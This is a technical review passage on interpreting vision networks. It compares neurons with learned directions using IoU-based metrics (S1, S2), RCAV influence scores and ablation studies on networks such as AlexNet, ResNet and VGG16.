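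The 2026 evidence for this criticism is less direct. Colin and colleagues compared the six models' interpretability with how well each model's representation agrees with human similarity judgements. Interpretability correlated strongly with agreement on broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, but not with agreement on fine visual differences. The comparison did not include the IoU between a detector's mask and a labelled concept, and six models are too few for a precise correlation. A direct test would compare IoU with human scores for the same neurons and learned directions.

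## Segmentation scores of neurons and of learned directions

Segmentation scores compare a detector's whole mask with the region that people labelled, so they count both the areas it marks wrongly and the areas it misses. A detector can be right almost every time it fires and still find only a small part of each object. IoU scores a single detector, so to compare sets of detectors, researchers have to combine hundreds of IoUs into one number. How they combine them affects how well neurons seem to perform.

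### Single filters and combinations in Net2Vec

Net2Vec, a method from 2018, learns to segment a concept by combining several of a layer's neurons, which its authors call filters. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, compare these combinations with single filters in the five convolutional layers of AlexNet, using 682 Broden concepts. Network Dissection starts with a neuron and looks for the concept that fits it best. Net2Vec starts with a concept and tries to segment it in two ways:

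- **Single filter:** choose the filter whose mask has the highest IoU with the concept on the training images.
- **Combination:** apply each filter's threshold, which lets through the top 0.5% of its values, then add up the thresholded maps with one learned weight per filter.

The combination differs slightly from a direction in activation space because the method thresholds each filter's activations before adding them. A filter just below its threshold adds nothing, whereas in an inner product it would add almost as much as a filter just above. The weights are also trained with labels, so the comparison shows what a layer's neurons can do together, not what a search without labels would find.

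Combinations of filters had a higher IoU than the best single filter for most concepts, by up to 0.4. They did worse for a smaller but still noticeable number of concepts. Most of these were small, filling about 1% of an image on average. AlexNet's fifth layer has a 13 by 13 grid, so such a concept covers fewer than two grid positions, and training the weights was unstable. Other concepts had too few training images, which led to overfitting.

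The best number of filters varied by object. In the fifth layer, the scores for aeroplanes and sofas kept improving as more filters were added. For birds and cows, they peaked at a small number of filters and then fell slightly. For bottles and chairs, they were low throughout and fell after the first filter. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) includes a 16-filter version of Net2Vec among its baselines, on the grounds that Fong and Vedaldi had found this number best for explaining objects. Sixteen is 6% of the 256 filters in AlexNet's fifth layer, so a combination can be useful without using most of the layer.

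The single filter with the highest IoU for a concept can still rank images of other things above images of that concept. For "train", that filter was filter 96 in the fifth layer, and the first train among its top images came 27th. Most of the top images for the learned combination of filters showed trains or similar-looking objects, including some buses.

Fong and Vedaldi also found 13 filters in this layer that each segmented several concepts with an IoU above 0.15, on both training and validation images. These are three of them, with their validation scores:

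| Filter | Concepts and IoU |
|---|---|
| 66 | sheep 0.21, horse 0.21, cow 0.20 |
| 32 | swimming pool 0.31, aquarium 0.26, pool table 0.26 |
| 248 | labyrinth 0.28, swirly 0.18, bicycle 0.18, steering wheel 0.15, paisley 0.15 |

Filter 66 seems to respond to the torso of a farm animal, and filter 248 to circular, swirling patterns. Each may therefore respond to a single kind of thing that Broden has no label for. Filter 66 would be labeled "sheep" because its IoU for "sheep" is 0.004 higher than for "horse". Even an IoU almost four times the 0.04 threshold does not guarantee that the chosen label is the only good one.

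### Mean IoU, S1 and S2

Net2Vec gives one result per concept. To score a whole set of directions, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, introduced two measures, S1 and S2, that don't require a fixed cut-off such as 0.04. Let φ_i be the IoU of detector i for its assigned concept on the validation images. For a set of I detectors, the three scores are

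mean IoU = (φ_1 + … + φ_I) / I

S1 = ∫₀¹ (number of detectors with φ_i ≥ ξ) dξ

S2 = ∫₀¹ (number of distinct labels that have a detector with φ_i ≥ ξ) dξ

Here ξ is a cut-off that ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose two detectors are named "lamp", with IoUs of 0.3 and 0.2, and a third is named "bed", with an IoU of 0.1.

| Cut-off ξ | Detectors that pass | Distinct labels that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 3 | 2 |
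| 0.1 to 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Above 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the first three rows covers a range of 0.1. S1 is therefore 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.6, and S2 is 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.4. The mean IoU is 0.2.

The integrals are simpler than they look. Detector i passes every cut-off from 0 up to φ_i, so it adds exactly φ_i to S1:

S1 = φ_1 + … + φ_I = I × mean IoU

A label passes until its best detector fails, so it adds the IoU of that detector to S2:

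S2 = sum over distinct labels of the highest φ_i for that label

In the example, S1 is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1, and S2 is 0.3 + 0.1.

Adding a detector to a set can never lower S1, however bad the detector is. An exact copy of the better lamp detector would detect nothing new, but it would raise S1 from 0.6 to 0.9 while S2 stayed at 0.4. Doumanoglou and colleagues chose not to divide S1 by the number of detectors, so that they could compare sets of different sizes in absolute terms. As a result, a large set of weak detectors can have a higher S1 than a small set of good ones.

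### The 2023 learned rotation

The 2023 method rotates the neuron axes to make the detectors' outputs sparse. Doumanoglou and colleagues compared it with the unrotated neurons in the last layer of two networks, a ResNet18 trained on scenes and a VGG16 with batch normalisation (VGG16BN) trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They published the scores as bar charts.

S1 was much higher for the rotation than for the neurons in both networks. S2 was clearly higher in ResNet18 but about the same in VGG16BN. So the rotated detectors for VGG16BN matched their labels better overall but did not cover the range of concepts any better. The rotation also scored higher than the neurons in an AlexNet trained on scenes and a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet.

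These results held for several settings of the minimum cluster size, although the setting mattered more in VGG16BN. Without the loss that enforces this minimum, S1 fell well below the neurons' score in both networks, whatever weight the researchers gave to the margin loss.

A comparison with detectors trained on labels shows how much duplicates can affect S1. The comparison used only object and part labels. The supervised method learned 660 directions, one per concept, while the rotation and the neurons each supplied 512. With only one direction per label, the supervised detectors scored the same on S1 and S2.

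The rotation had a higher S1 than the supervised detectors in both networks, and in VGG16BN even the neurons did. The supervised detectors did much better than the rotation on S2, especially in ResNet18. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that a concept may lie along several directions, which a method limited to one direction per concept would miss. This is possible, but S1 would also be high if several detectors responded to much the same thing, so a high S1 doesn't show that the extra directions are useful.

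### Neurons and EDDP-U in five networks

The 2025 comparison uses the same scores for neurons and EDDP-U, with as many learned detectors as neurons. Because the counts are equal, S1 and mean IoU give nearly the same comparison within a network, and the gap in scores can't be due to the number of detectors.

| Network | S1, neurons | S1, EDDP-U | S2, neurons | S2, EDDP-U | Mean IoU, neurons | Mean IoU, EDDP-U |
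|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 34.6 | 52.5 | 18.7 | 37.8 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EfficientNet | 35.9 | 40.4 | 7.1 | 19.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Inception-v3 | 84.6 | 170.8 | 14.3 | 32.1 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| VGG16 | 30.6 | 41.2 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| ResNet50 | 90.4 | 209.2 | 16.6 | 33.0 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

EDDP-U has a higher S1 than the neurons in every network, with the difference ranging from 12% in EfficientNet to 132% in ResNet50. Its S2 is about twice that of the neurons or more in every network except VGG16, where it is 8% higher. In ResNet18 and Inception-v3, EDDP-U's published mean IoU is slightly higher than S1 divided by the number of detectors, possibly because the published mean leaves out a few detectors.

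S1 is unsuitable for comparing networks with different numbers of neurons. Inception-v3 has four times as many neurons as ResNet18, so their S1 is more than twice as high even though their mean IoU is lower.

All the mean IoUs are low. Even the detectors that Doumanoglou and colleagues trained for ResNet18 with labels reached only 0.20. The coarse grid probably contributes, since each position in a 7 by 7 grid covers about 2% of the image. Consistent with this, Fong and Vedaldi found that two GoogLeNet layers with 14 by 14 grids segmented concepts better than later layers with 7 by 7 grids.

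A low IoU also doesn't always mean a detector responds to a mixture of concepts. Doumanoglou and colleagues show several EfficientNet detectors that score below 0.04 but seem to respond to a single concept in the example images.

The F1 scores are a reason for caution about the gap in ResNet18. EDDP-U's mean IoU there is over 50% higher than that of neurons, but its mean F1 is almost the same, at 0.31 compared with 0.30. Both scores combine precision with recall, but the F1 scores count patches, while the IoUs compare enlarged masks with labels at a finer resolution. If both scores had been computed on the same data, a mean F1 of 0.30 would imply a mean IoU of at least 0.18, whereas the reported value for neurons is 0.07.

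Thresholds also complicate the comparison. EDDP-U's learned thresholds can suit each concept, though it doesn't benefit from larger masks overall, since its detectors fire less often than the neurons on average. The 2025 experiment that refitted EDDP-C's thresholds did not report segmentation scores, so the effect of refitting on IoU is unknown.

The scores also depend on how many clusters EDDP learns. In Inception-v3, EDDP-U had an S1 of 210.4 with 1,792 clusters and 170.8 with 2,048. S1 could fall because the larger set came from a new training run in which all the directions could change, whereas adding detectors to a fixed set can't lower S1. S2 rose from 25.8 to 32.1, so the larger set covered concepts more broadly even though its detectors were worse on average.

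### Detectors that pass the 0.04 threshold

By Network Dissection's usual count, the advantage of learned directions is less consistent.

| Network | Neurons that pass | Distinct labels | EDDP-U detectors that pass | Distinct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 414 of 512 | 204 | 407 of 512 | 264 |
| EfficientNet | 223 of 1,280 | 70 | 313 of 1,280 | 137 |
| Inception-v3 | 833 of 2,048 | 138 | 987 of 2,048 | 256 |
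| VGG16 | 312 of 512 | 90 | 377 of 512 | 86 |
| ResNet50 | 1,134 of 2,048 | 205 | 1,909 of 2,048 | 265 |

In ResNet18, slightly more neurons than EDDP-U detectors pass the 0.04 threshold, although EDDP-U's S1 is much higher. The count does not reflect how far above the threshold a detector lies. Each detector that fails can add at most 0.04 to S1, so the average contribution of those that pass must be between 0.07 and 0.08 for the neurons and between 0.12 and 0.13 for EDDP-U. The learned directions also have 60 more distinct labels, so fewer of them repeat a concept.

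In VGG16, the neurons match a slightly larger number of distinct labels than EDDP-U. They match more kinds of scene (17 against 10) and texture (23 against 19), while EDDP-U matches more kinds of object (40 against 34). EDDP-U has many more detectors for object parts, but both sets cover only 14 part names. Its S1 is 35% higher than the neurons' but its S2 is barely higher, because most of the improvement comes from repeated labels.

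ResNet50 has the largest gap in S1. Labels repeat there too, with about seven passing detectors per distinct label for EDDP-U and between five and six for the neurons. For both sets, S2 is less than a fifth of S1, so over four fifths of S1 comes from detectors that share a label with a better one. EDDP-U still has nearly twice the neurons' S2, so its advantage doesn't depend on duplicates, but S1 overstates how much more of the concept vocabulary it covers.

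### Whether repeated labels are useful

Detectors with the same label could each find a different part of a concept, such as a different kind of chair. Doumanoglou and colleagues observed that such detectors mostly fire on different patches. If they are complementary, combining them should produce a better mask than any one alone.

For EDDP-C in ResNet18, combining detectors with the same name raised recall, but the segmentation scores are less favourable:

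| ResNet18 detectors | S1 | S2 | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDDP-C | 50.3 | 37.0 | 0.10 |
| EDDP-C, same-name detectors combined | 30.8 | 30.8 | 0.11 |
| Trained with labels | 54.7 | 54.7 | 0.20 |

S1 has to fall when there are fewer detectors, so the fall in S2 is more informative. Before the combination, S2 is the sum of the IoUs of the best single detector for each label, and afterwards it is the sum of the IoUs of the combined detectors. S2 fell from 37.0 to 30.8, so the combined detectors were worse on average than the best single ones.

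The omission of labels below 0.04 from the combined set cannot fully explain this. At most 105 detectors were below that threshold, so they could account for no more than 4.2 points of S2. On average, adding the weaker detectors must have brought in enough wrong area to lower the scores. Some labels may still benefit from several directions, but these results do not support treating every repeated label as a newly found part of a concept.

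The same table shows why S1 is a poor summary on its own. The detectors trained with labels have twice the mean IoU of EDDP-C, but EDDP-C's S1 is only 8% lower because it has 512 detectors and they have about 270.

### The older perpendicular methods

The 2023 and 2024 methods both keep the learned directions perpendicular to each other, like the neuron axes. Doumanoglou and colleagues compared these methods with EDDP in two networks, using as many directions as neurons. The table also includes the neurons' scores from the main comparison.

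| Directions | ResNet18, S1 | ResNet18, S2 | ResNet50, S1 | ResNet50, S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 34.6 | 18.7 | 90.4 | 16.6 |
| 2023 rotation | 60.9 | 28.4 | 124.7 | 18.5 |
| 2024 method | 69.4 | 31.5 | 131.7 | 26.9 |
| 2024 method with uncertainty region alignment | 67.3 | 32.2 | 158.8 | 33.0 |
| EDDP-U | 52.5 | 37.8 | 209.2 | 33.0 |
| EDDP-C | 50.3 | 37.0 | 126.5 | 36.0 |

Every learned set does better than the neurons on both scores. Rotating the neuron axes, which keeps them at right angles to each other, is therefore enough to improve segmentation. In ResNet18, the 2023 rotation raises S1 by 76% and S2 by 51%. In ResNet50, it raises S1 by 38% but S2 by only 11%.

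In ResNet18, the older methods also have a higher S1 than either version of EDDP, although EDDP has a higher S2. An experiment with 448 directions helps explain this. Removing the perpendicular constraint without adding new losses made the detectors more precise, but their recall fell from 0.30 to 0.18, so their masks missed more of the concepts. S1 fell from 54.3 to 40.9, and S2 from 26.4 to 19.1.

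Adding EDDP's two clustering losses and uncertainty region alignment made up for some of this. S2 reached 32.1, higher than for the perpendicular directions, but S1 recovered only to 47.5. In EfficientNet, the perpendicular directions likewise had a higher S1 (46.9) than EDDP-U with the same number of clusters (31.4). They also scored higher than EfficientNet's neurons (35.9), although there are 160 more neurons than directions.

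In ResNet50, by contrast, removing the constraint and adding the clustering losses raised S1 from 121.7 to 157.5, even without uncertainty region alignment. Using labels to tune the 2024 method's loss weights may have helped that method in ResNet18, but this can't explain why the perpendicular directions also did well in EfficientNet.

EfficientNet's scores are sensitive to other settings too. With 1,120 clusters, requiring a wider margin raised EDDP-U's S1 from 31.4 to 37.5 and its S2 from 16.5 to 23.0. This increase in S1 is larger than the 4.5-point gap between neurons and EDDP-U in the main comparison, so that gap is weak evidence about which approach is better for this network. The gap in S2 is much larger and doesn't depend on the choice of margin.

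### PCA and the limits of counting

PCA has the highest S1 in the main comparison on EfficientNet, at 48.0, compared with 40.4 for EDDP-U and 35.9 for neurons. Its S2 of 3.1 is the lowest of the three. Of the 179 PCA directions that pass the 0.04 threshold, 80 have labels for object parts, but there are only four different labels among them.

On VGG16, PCA has 470 passing detectors, compared with 377 for EDDP-U and 312 for neurons, although its mean precision is only 0.29. The 470 PCA directions have 38 distinct labels, and 263 of them share 11 object names.

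Mask size can explain why imprecise detectors pass so often. Judging by the redundancy scores, PCA's directions fire on about 2% of patches in both networks, while neurons fire on about 0.4%. If a concept covers 10% of the pixels, a mask that covers 2% of them can reach an IoU of 0.04 with just 23% of its area on the concept, but a mask that covers 0.4% must lie entirely on the concept.

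## Influence on the network's predictions

Researchers find out which directions a network uses by changing the activations and recording what happens to the output. They can't infer this from how well a direction detects a concept, because a reliable detector can have no effect on the network's predictions, and a direction that nobody can name may change many of them.

### The RCAV test

The 2025 comparison uses a test called RCAV (Robust Concept Activation Vectors), which Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*. For an image x of class k, it moves the layer's output f(x) a step of length α along a unit vector v, and records the change in the probability of class k:

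s(x) = g_k(f(x) + αv) − g_k(f(x))

Here g_k is the part of the network above the layer, which computes the probability of class k. The score for the class depends on the share of its images for which this probability does not fall. On the scale that Doumanoglou and colleagues use, which runs from −1 to 1, it is

S_k = 2 × share − 1

If the step raises the probability of "bedroom" in 90 of 100 bedroom images and lowers it in the rest, the score is 0.8. If the probability rises in 50 images and falls in the rest, the score is 0, and if it rises in 10, the score is −0.8.

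The influence score of a set of directions is the average of |S_k| over all directions and classes. Doumanoglou and colleagues take a step of size 5 at every grid position. For EDDP, they step along the encoding direction, which is the direction embeddings move in when more of the concept is present. The table gives the results for sets with as many directions as there are neurons.

| Network | Neurons | EDDP-U | EDDP-C | PCA |
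|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| EfficientNet | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| VGG16 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| ResNet50 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Neurons score higher than EDDP-U in three networks, but the gap is more than 0.01 only in ResNet18. In ResNet18, a step along a neuron's direction moves the class probability the same way in an average of 84.5% of images, compared with 80.5% for EDDP-U. EDDP-U scores higher in VGG16. PCA, the least interpretable set on most measures, scores highest or ties for highest in every network except VGG16.

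### What a high score means

RCAV's class score ignores how much the class probability changes, as Doumanoglou and colleagues acknowledge. A direction that raises the probability by 0.0001 in every image scores 1, while one that raises it by 0.4 in 70% of images and lowers it slightly in the rest scores only 0.4.

The best evidence for RCAV concerns s(x), the change for a single image, which includes size as well as sign. Pfau and colleagues trained a network on images of lymph nodes in which they had increased the contrast of cancerous tissue. They then changed the contrast of test images by 3% and recorded how much the predictions changed. Given two images, RCAV correctly identified the more sensitive one 92% of the time, while an older method based on gradients was right 45% of the time. This supports s(x) as a measure of influence, but keeping only its sign discards much of that information.

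Pfau and colleagues also found that random vectors get nonzero scores, so they compared each direction with "noise" directions learned from the same images with shuffled labels. The influence score in the table is not corrected in this way, and the comparison includes no random directions as a baseline, so it is unclear whether 0.95 is high.

The design of every network except VGG16 gives a reason to expect high scores from almost any direction. The layers above the last convolution just average the embeddings over all positions and apply one linear layer. If that layer has weights c_k for class k, the step adds the same amount, α(c_k·v), to the class's logit (its output before conversion to a probability) for every image. The probability of class k rises if its logit gains more than the average gain of rival classes, with likelier rivals given more weight. When the images of a class all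 have similar rivals, the probability will move the same way in nearly all of them, even if v is random.

### Interpretability and influence

In ResNet18, the four sets' ranking by influence is the reverse of their ranking by precision. Doumanoglou and colleagues see a broader tendency for interpretable directions to be less influential. They suggest that less interpretable directions represent mixtures and so affect many classes, while interpretable ones have a more targeted effect on particular classes.

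The influence score is, in one sense, higher for directions that affect many classes, because it weights every class equally. A direction with a small but consistent effect on all 365 scene classes scores higher than one with a large effect on the bedroom class and an inconsistent effect on the others.

However, a targeted direction can still score high, because the probabilities of all classes add up to 1. Suppose there are three classes and a step raises only the logit of class 1. The probability of class 1 then rises and the other two probabilities fall in every image, so all three absolute scores are 1.

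If the step instead adds 1 to the logit of class 1 and 0.5 to that of class 2, class 1 still always rises and class 3 always falls. Class 2 rises in images where class 3 is more likely than class 1, and falls where class 1 is more likely. If the two cases are equally common, class 2's score is 0 and the average over the classes is 0.67. The step that changes more logits has the lower score, so the suggested explanation doesn't follow from how the test works.

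A better test would measure the size of the change in every class. Researchers could count how many classes each direction changes by more than one percentage point, and check whether precise detectors change fewer. Doing this among the neurons alone would show whether the relationship holds within one set of directions. They would also need to scale the step for each direction, since a step of 5 may be ordinary along PCA's first component but far outside the data along its last.

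The evidence for a general trade-off is weak because it comes mainly from ResNet18, and VGG16 shows the opposite pattern. VGG16 is the only one of the five networks with several nonlinear layers above the last convolution. This could explain the difference, but one network is not enough to tell.

A comparison with supervised directions in ResNet18 adds little. Doumanoglou and colleagues estimated encoding directions from Broden's labels and found that these were more influential than EDDP-C's in 34% of combinations of concept and class. They take a figure below 50% to mean that the supervised directions have less influence, but a supervised direction counted only if it was more influential than every EDDP-C direction with the same name. If two EDDP-C directions share the name and all three directions are equally influential, the supervised one will rank first only a third of the time.

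In ResNet50, with 1,792 directions, EDDP's two variants have almost equal influence scores, but 1,353 of EDDP-C's directions have a statistically significant effect on at least one class, compared with 393 of EDDP-U's. Doumanoglou and colleagues don't report this count for neurons.

Many of the significant direction-class pairs could also be due to chance. With the settings used, a direction is significant for a class only if it beats all 100 noise directions. A direction no different from noise would do so about 1% of the time, or less if there are ties. With 448 directions and 365 classes in ResNet18, chance could produce up to about 1,600 significant pairs, compared with the 1,565 found for EDDP-U.

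### A concept with a known effect

Influence is easier to judge when researchers know what the network relies on. Doumanoglou and colleagues trained a small network to recognise bishops, knights and rooks, and put the word "rook" in the corner of half the rook images. The network learned to use this watermark. When every test image carried the watermark, the network classified every piece as a rook, and its accuracy was 34%.

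EDDP found a detector for the watermark with an IoU of 0.85. Its RCAV scores were 1 for rooks and −1 for the other two pieces, as expected. Doumanoglou and colleagues then reduced the activations along its encoding direction wherever the detector fired. Accuracy on the watermarked images rose to 65%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 93% to 92%.

Moving the activations along the detector's decoding direction instead brought no improvement. Changing a single neuron also moves the activations along a decoding direction, so it may be a poor substitute for adding or removing the neuron's concept.

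### Switching neurons off

An older way to measure influence is *ablation*, which sets a neuron to zero at every position and measures how much worse the network performs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to test whether class-selective neurons matter most. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

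where μ_max is its average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest its average on all other classes. A neuron with averages of 6 and 2 has a selectivity of 0.5. One that responds to a single class has a selectivity of 1.

Selective neurons were no more important than others. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was −0.43, mostly because of the early layers. In the later layers, and in a ResNet trained on ImageNet, ablating selective neurons did about as much damage as ablating unselective ones.

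Networks that generalised better depended less on single neurons. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and removed growing numbers of neurons. This affected the five networks with the best accuracy on new images less than the five with the worst. Removing neurons also affected networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, more than those trained on correct labels.

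Morcos and colleagues warned that interpreting a network through its highly selective neurons might be misleading. They noted that they had not measured selectivity for features, such as wheels, so the result may not apply to concept detectors. They also measured damage as the loss over all classes together, which can hide a large effect on a single class.

### Damage to single classes

Later in 2018, Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* and measured accuracy for each class separately. One neuron in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms.

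The two results are compatible because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 23/365, or about 0.06 points, and small gains in other classes can offset part of this drop.

For more than half of the neurons in the layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst result out of 365 classes exaggerates a neuron's importance, but Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the same layer, and those results have the same bias. The largest loss in any class was generally greater for neurons than for random directions, in both AlexNet and ResNet18. This is causal evidence that the neuron axes are special compared with random directions. The study didn't test directions learned from activations.

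In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed groups of neurons from the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 network trained on scenes. The four neurons that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50%, and at choosing the right class out of all 365.

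| Neurons removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

With 4% of the layer's neurons removed, the network could hardly recognise ski resorts, yet its overall accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. Failing completely on one of the 365 classes would lower overall accuracy by at most 100/365, or 0.27 points, so accuracy must have fallen on other classes too.

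The pattern held across all 365 classes. Removing each class's 20 most important neurons reduced average accuracy on the two-way task to 53.0%. Bau and colleagues chose the neurons using training images and measured accuracy on separate ones, so chance in the selection can't explain the drop.

They also found that the neurons with the highest IoU were important to many classes, while neurons that mattered to one class or none matched concepts less well. For example, a snow detector could be useful for recognizing ski resorts, glaciers and mountain cabins. This finding is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that interpretable directions affect few classes. However, the two studies measure influence differently, and a pattern found among neurons may not hold when neurons are compared with learned directions.

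### The limits of ablation

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some neurons matter to most classes, others to particular classes, and some to none. But a neuron may seem not to matter only because another can substitute for it. Suppose neurons a and b both have the value 1 when the image contains a lamp, and the later layers compute 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). The result is 1 with both neurons, 1 after removing either, and 0 after removing both. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives such redundancy as a reason that removing one neuron at a time can mislead.

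Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. According to the summary in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks don't need to learn class selectivity, and learning it sometimes makes them worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity is important early in training. So a network may rely on its selective neurons even though another network could do the same task without them.

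A neuron's measured importance also depends partly on what value replaces its activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing neurons at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero.

### What ablation adds to a neuron's label

Ablation can check a neuron's label without relying on its top images. If a neuron labelled "bed" matters mainly for classifying bedrooms and youth hostels, its label describes something that the network uses. Zhou and colleagues tested the link between concepts and classes by using a neuron's IoU with each Broden concept to predict which class its removal would damage most. In two networks that they had not used to fit the predictor, it was right for 39% of neurons, compared with 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes.

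If setting a neuron to zero lowers the network's accuracy on one concept, this does not show that the neuron carries only that concept. In the two-channel layer with concepts A (3, 1), B (1, 3) and C (3, 3), suppose the network recognises A with the direction (1, −1) and a threshold of 1, and C with the direction (1, 1) and a threshold of 5. Setting neuron 1 to zero turns A into (0, 1) and C into (0, 3). Their values along these directions become −1 and 3, both below threshold, so the network misses both concepts. A researcher who tested only A might call neuron 1 an A detector, although it has the same value for A and C.
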